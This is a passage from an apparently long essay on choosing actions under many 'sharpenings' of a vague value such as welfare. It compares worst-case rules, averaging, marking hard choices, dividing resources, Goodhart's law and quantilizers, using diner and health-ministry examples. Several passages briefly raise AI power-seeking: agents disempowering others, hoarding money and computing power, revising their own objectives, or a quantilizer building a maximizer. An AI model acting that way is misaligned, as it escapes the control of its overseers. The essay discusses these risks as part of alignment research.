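Steiner therefore thinks his preference for pessimistic models can be reasonable here, though it wouldn't be if he were looking for the one true model. He doesn't want an outcome that makes him ecstatic according to one model when other reasonable models give no clear evaluation of it. Another way to avoid such outcomes is to penalize disagreement that comes from unusually high ratings.

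This argument removes the usual reason for averaging, but it doesn't show that pessimism is correct. Steiner derives pessimism from his conservative meta-preference, and an adventurous diner might have the opposite one. She could also average for a different reason, such as wanting to give every sharpening equal weight.

The worst-case rule has one clear advantage if the system can always leave things as they are and scores each plan by how much it improves on the present under each sharpening. The present then scores zero under every sharpening, so the plan with the highest worst score can't be worse than the present under any sharpening on the list. That plan can still have large regret.

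A penalty for disagreement gives no such guarantee and can rank an option below one that is never better. One version, similar to a method that Coste and colleagues used with reward models, subtracts half the standard deviation of the scores from their average. The mystery dish gets −48, the pizza 7.5 and the omelette 8, so the diner has the omelette. But a meal that scored 2 under all ten sharpenings would still get 2 and rank above the mystery dish, even though the mystery dish scores at least as high under each one. The system should therefore remove dominated options before applying a penalty for disagreement.

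### What pessimism costs

The worst-case rule can give up a lot under most sharpenings for a small gain under one. If the restaurant offers a feast that scores 1,000 under the first nine sharpenings and 7 under the tenth, the rule still picks the omelette, which scores 8 under all ten. The diner gains one point under the tenth sharpening and loses 992 under each of the other nine.

Judging by many sharpenings at once can also lead to paralysis. Adding a sharpening to the list can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it. If the list is long enough, every ambitious plan may be worse than the present under at least one sharpening, and the ministry will never change its budget. That is a serious problem if the present budget allows a lot of suffering that counts as bad under nearly every sharpening.

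The choice also depends on which sharpenings the ministry accepts. Under the first nine alone, the worst-case rule picks the pizza. The tenth changes the choice to the omelette. An eleventh that gave the omelette 1 and the other two meals 5 would change it back to the pizza. Anyone who wanted to block a plan would only have to get the ministry to accept one sharpening that scores it badly, so real people arguing about what "welfare" can mean would end up arguing over who gets a veto.

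Troffaes points out that as someone's beliefs become more exact, fewer options are best under at least one acceptable probability. The worst-case rule, by contrast, usually picks a single option however little the person knows, which can give the false impression that the evidence was enough to decide between the options. He also notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against using the worst-case rule for sequences of decisions.

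### Systems that can be undecided

A system that follows any of the rules for combining scores still has to pick something. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should sometimes be unsure what to pick, and that they shouldn't have exact objective functions.

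Eckersley's argument starts from proofs in population ethics that several attractive principles conflict. Each principle ranks one possible population above another, and together the rankings form a circle, so no consistent ordering can satisfy them all. He considers two ways to keep the principles without a contradiction.

One option is to let the system leave some comparisons undecided. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be undecided. If only one were undecided, the others would form a chain that settled it.

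The other is to give each comparison a probability. If n principles can't all hold, their probabilities of failing must add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities must be 1/n or more. In a circle of four principles, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of failing.

These results show that anyone who wants to respect all the principles has to accept some indecision, but they don't show how to handle it. Eckersley suggests several responses, though he considers none of them ideal. An undecided system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better option, or do research that might settle the question.

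Assigning probabilities to the sharpenings allows more definite rules. One is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. If the diner considers the ten sharpenings equally likely, the pizza has a 90 percent chance of being best, so she orders it. This rule ignores how much is at stake under the tenth sharpening. The same flaw would lead Williams's doctor to prescribe a drug that might kill the patient.

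Another of Eckersley's rules is to choose at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best, in proportion to their probabilities of being best. The diner would then have the pizza nine times in ten and the mystery dish otherwise, with an expected score of 8.3 under the first nine sharpenings and 102.7 under the tenth. Like the earlier lottery, this beats the omelette under all ten.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of those objectives. If he is right, using many sharpenings would make an AI system safer even when it didn't improve the choice of a plan. The second conjecture is doubtful, though, because money, energy and computing power are useful under almost any sharpening, so a system that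 is unsure what welfare is may still be confident that more resources would help it promote welfare.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) asks whether a system can tell that a choice is hard. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student has to decide whether to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his mother. He finds neither option better and, as in the earlier choice between two charities, slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other. A system that maximizes a weighted sum can't represent this, because it scores one option higher or both exactly the same, and any improvement to one breaks a tie.

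Engineers sometimes use a Pareto set instead, which contains every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Wang describes a simulation of liver transplants that compared hundreds of policies this way and left the final choice to policymakers. But a Pareto set doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both belong to the set.

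Wang's tentative solution is close to judging by many sharpenings. The system contains several scoring functions that give the objectives slightly different weights. It prefers an option if all the functions favour it, and marks the choice as hard if they conflict. By this test, every choice between two of the three meals is hard. Raising the omelette's score to 8.5 under all ten sharpenings doesn't change that, so the omelette and the pizza aren't merely tied.

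After marking a choice as hard, the system could refer it to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference, somewhat as Williams's voter makes up her mind. A self-driving car often has no time to ask a person, and picking at random seems inappropriate when the stakes are high. Wang knows of no technology that allows AI systems to revise their objectives as people do, and warns that a system free to do so might adopt objectives that conflict with ours.

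Wang explores the solution only conceptually and doesn't test it. For the ministry, it would work well as a check on a single proposal. Surgery is better than the present budget at weights of both 0.2 and 0.4, so the system could recommend it. The harsh drug is better at only one of these weights, so the system would refer it to an official. The test is less useful for picking the best of a million plans. Some other plan will often beat the leading one at some admissible weight, and officials would then have to settle most of the choices they had hoped to delegate.

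### Dividing resources between sharpenings

Sometimes the diner doesn't have to choose just one option. If she eats out twenty times, she can have the mystery dish once and the pizza nineteen times. Her average score is then 8.65 under the first nine sharpenings and 52.85 under the tenth. These are the same as the expected scores in the lottery, but she gets them for certain.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, considers dividing the universe between groups with different values. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, and a minority of utilitarians want as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then consider the outcome nearly as good as possible.

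Groups can also share the same resources. Some might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, and a society of blissful and wise people could satisfy both. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good", and it can be worth much more to each group than having half of the resources to itself.

Dividing resources among the views works badly when value grows in proportion to resources under every view and each view has its own very particular best use for them. If ten such views get equal shares, and what each share produces is worthless under the other nine views, the outcome has only a tenth of the possible value under each view, a regret of 90 percent.

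Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because nobody can worship both deities in a single act. The sharpenings of a vague value may resemble Annie and Bob, in that they concern the same thing but differ over the details. But they don't always conflict so sharply. If one of Carlsmith's hedonists weights excitement at 0.51 and contentment at 0.49, and another does the reverse, a universe that is half excitement and half contentment scores 0.50 under both formulas, close to the maximum of 0.51.

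Dividing resources among sharpenings can do harm when what is good under one is bad under another. In the earlier population example, a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 1 are best on the total view, while ten billion lives with a wellbeing of 50 are best on the view with a critical level of 2. If half of the resources go to each view's preferred population, and half of each population is created, the result is worth 750 billion on the total view but −260 billion on the other, which is worse than an empty world. A shared choice to create only the smaller population works better here, because it would be worth 500 billion on the total view and 480 billion on the other.

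When real groups hold the different views, they can also make threats. One group might threaten to mistreat animals unless a group that cares about animals hands over its resources. Forethought warns that even a few carried-out threats could eliminate most of the future's value, according to views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. A single system that divides a budget between its own formulas doesn't face this problem, because formulas can't threaten each other.

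Division also fails if a few people hold most of the power, since they may not share the views that matter, or if a majority bans what a minority values. The ministry's engineers hold such power on a small scale, because a sharpening they never write down gets no share of the budget. Some choices can't be divided at all. In the trolley problem, someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and Steiner says he wouldn't settle the conflict by pushing the lever one way for a while and then the other.

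### An average is one more exact function

For the ministry, averaging the sharpenings is the same as choosing one of them, because the average of the eleven formulas with weights from 0.20 to 0.40 is the formula with a weight of 0.30.

A weight of 0.30 is still a better choice than 0.20. No admissible weight is more than 0.10 away from it, so the largest possible disagreement about any plan is half as big. But the basic problem remains. Suppose a drug adds 31,000 years of life and 100,000 years of pain. It is 1,000 points better than the present budget at 0.30 and 9,000 points worse at 0.40. If nothing else beats the present budget, a system that averages will choose the drug.

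*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes the general version of this argument against Armstrong's proposal that an AI system can avoid Goodhart's law by spreading its probability over many possible value functions. It argues that a weighted average of several slightly wrong functions is also a slightly wrong function. The average may withstand more optimization than any one of them, but there is no obvious reason it should withstand an unlimited amount. The worst-case rule has the same weakness, since the lowest of several scores is also an exact function of the plan.

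A weight in an average sets how much of one score the system will trade for another, not what share of the resources each function gets. If a system gives equal weight to the number of paperclips and the number of staples, and paperclips take slightly less metal, it makes only paperclips. In the worst case, according to *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a function needs more than half of the total weight to be sure of any consideration. In the rescaled average of the three meals, the tenth sharpening has a tenth of the weight, yet the diner ends up with the pizza, which scores lowest under it.

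A reply below the essay points out that this depends on the functions' shape. If a value function falls steeply when some important good runs short, optimizing an average that includes it will tend to preserve that good. The formulas for pleasure and novelty behave this way. Optimizing one of the two most extreme versions lowers the other by about 8 percent, but optimizing their average leads to an equal split, which lowers each by only 2 percent. The essay's author also thinks it plausible that functions learned from the same human behaviour overlap enough to make it hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. Admissible sharpenings overlap in a similar way, at least on the clear cases.

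The more serious danger comes from sharpenings left off the list. Suppose a planner judges lives by ten weighted sums of company (a) and solitude (b), which differ only in the weight they give company, from 0.51 to 0.60. All ten score a life of constant company highest, so the planner eliminates solitude whether it goes by the average score or the worst one. If √(ab) is also an admissible formula for a good life, the planner has left out a sharpening that scores this life zero, and using ten weighted sums instead of one did not guard against that.

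The planner could add √(ab) to the list, but other sharpenings may still be missing. A long list also seems safer than it is if its members are all variations on one idea.

The ministry also can't include every admissible sharpening, because the boundary of the admissible is vague too. Suppose nothing settles whether a weight of 0.45 for moderate pain is still a reasonable reading of "welfare". A treatment that adds 42,000 years of life and 100,000 years of pain scores 2,000 points above the present budget at a weight of 0.40 and 3,000 below it at 0.45. Under the worst-case rule, whether the ministry may fund the treatment depends entirely on whether 0.45 is admissible. An average is steadier here, since adding 0.45 to the other eleven weights raises their average only from 0.30 to about 0.31, but the tenth sharpening of a good dinner showed that it isn't always steadier.

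The ministry could give borderline sharpenings less weight, but it would have to decide exactly how much less. It also has to choose among several rules for combining the scores that seem acceptable. If the pick of each of the first four rules in the table counted as one vote, the mystery dish would win with two votes, and the omelette and the pizza would get one each. But the only reason to accept that result would be the choice of those four rules.

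This regress matters most when the later choices strongly affect which plan wins. If every reasonable list and every reasonable rule leads to surgery, the ministry can choose surgery without finding the perfect way to combine its formulas. But if small changes to the list lead to completely different plans, the top plan probably won because of the details of the method.

### Choosing without searching for the maximum

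One response is to optimize less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the prediction that optimizing an imperfect proxy improves performance on the true objective up to a critical point and then lowers it. If we treat each sharpening as the true objective, each may have its own critical point. To be safe under all of them, a system would have to stop at the earliest critical point, but it can't locate the critical point for a sharpening that nobody has written down.

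Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the "quantilizer," a method that doesn't require such a list. The institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share, for example the top 10 percent.

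Suppose the diner usually has the omelette half the time, the pizza 49.9 percent of the time and the mystery dish once in a thousand dinners. A quantilizer that ranks meals by their average score and uses the top 10 percent will pick the mystery dish 1 percent of the time and the pizza 99 percent of the time. The expected score is 8.93 under the first nine sharpenings and 12.97 under the tenth, which is again better than the omelette under all ten. Maximizing the same average would give her the mystery dish every time.

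The method also limits expected harm. No action can be more than ten times as likely among the top 10 percent as it was under γ. So if every action's loss is zero or more, the expected loss is at most ten times what it would be if the system drew from γ. For the top 1 percent, the limit is a hundred times. According to MIRI, Taylor proves that no other strategy does better while limiting losses in this way.

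The limit applies to losses under any sharpening, including one that nobody has thought of. Suppose one ordinary health plan in 10,000 would lose 10 million points under such a sharpening. Picking an ordinary plan at random has an expected loss of 1,000 points. Picking at random from the top 1 percent has an expected loss of at most 100,000, even if all the harmful plans are in that group. A maximizer always picks the top-ranked plan, and if that plan is harmful, it loses the full 10 million.

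Whether a quantilizer does better than picking the highest-scoring option depends on how the sharpenings are related. In the earlier model where one option in a thousand has a huge unshared part, the best of 10,000 options under one sharpening averages about zero under the other. A quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent averages about 2.4, because only a tenth of those options have the huge unshared part. But in the model with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the quantilizer averages 2.1, while the best of a million options averages 3.9.

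MIRI also considers the objection that a system aiming for a good result rather than the best one might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if building a maximizer is rare under γ.

The method therefore depends heavily on γ. It works poorly if ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences. It also works poorly in repeated games. Over ten choices, each from the top 10 percent, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under γ, so the limit on losses soon becomes useless.

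The ministry could base γ on the plans its officials have proposed over the past twenty years. That would keep the system close to the familiar range, but it would also exclude new treatments, which are one of the main reasons to use a powerful system. If the ministry instead lets an AI system generate the plans in γ, it can no longer assume that a typical plan is harmless.
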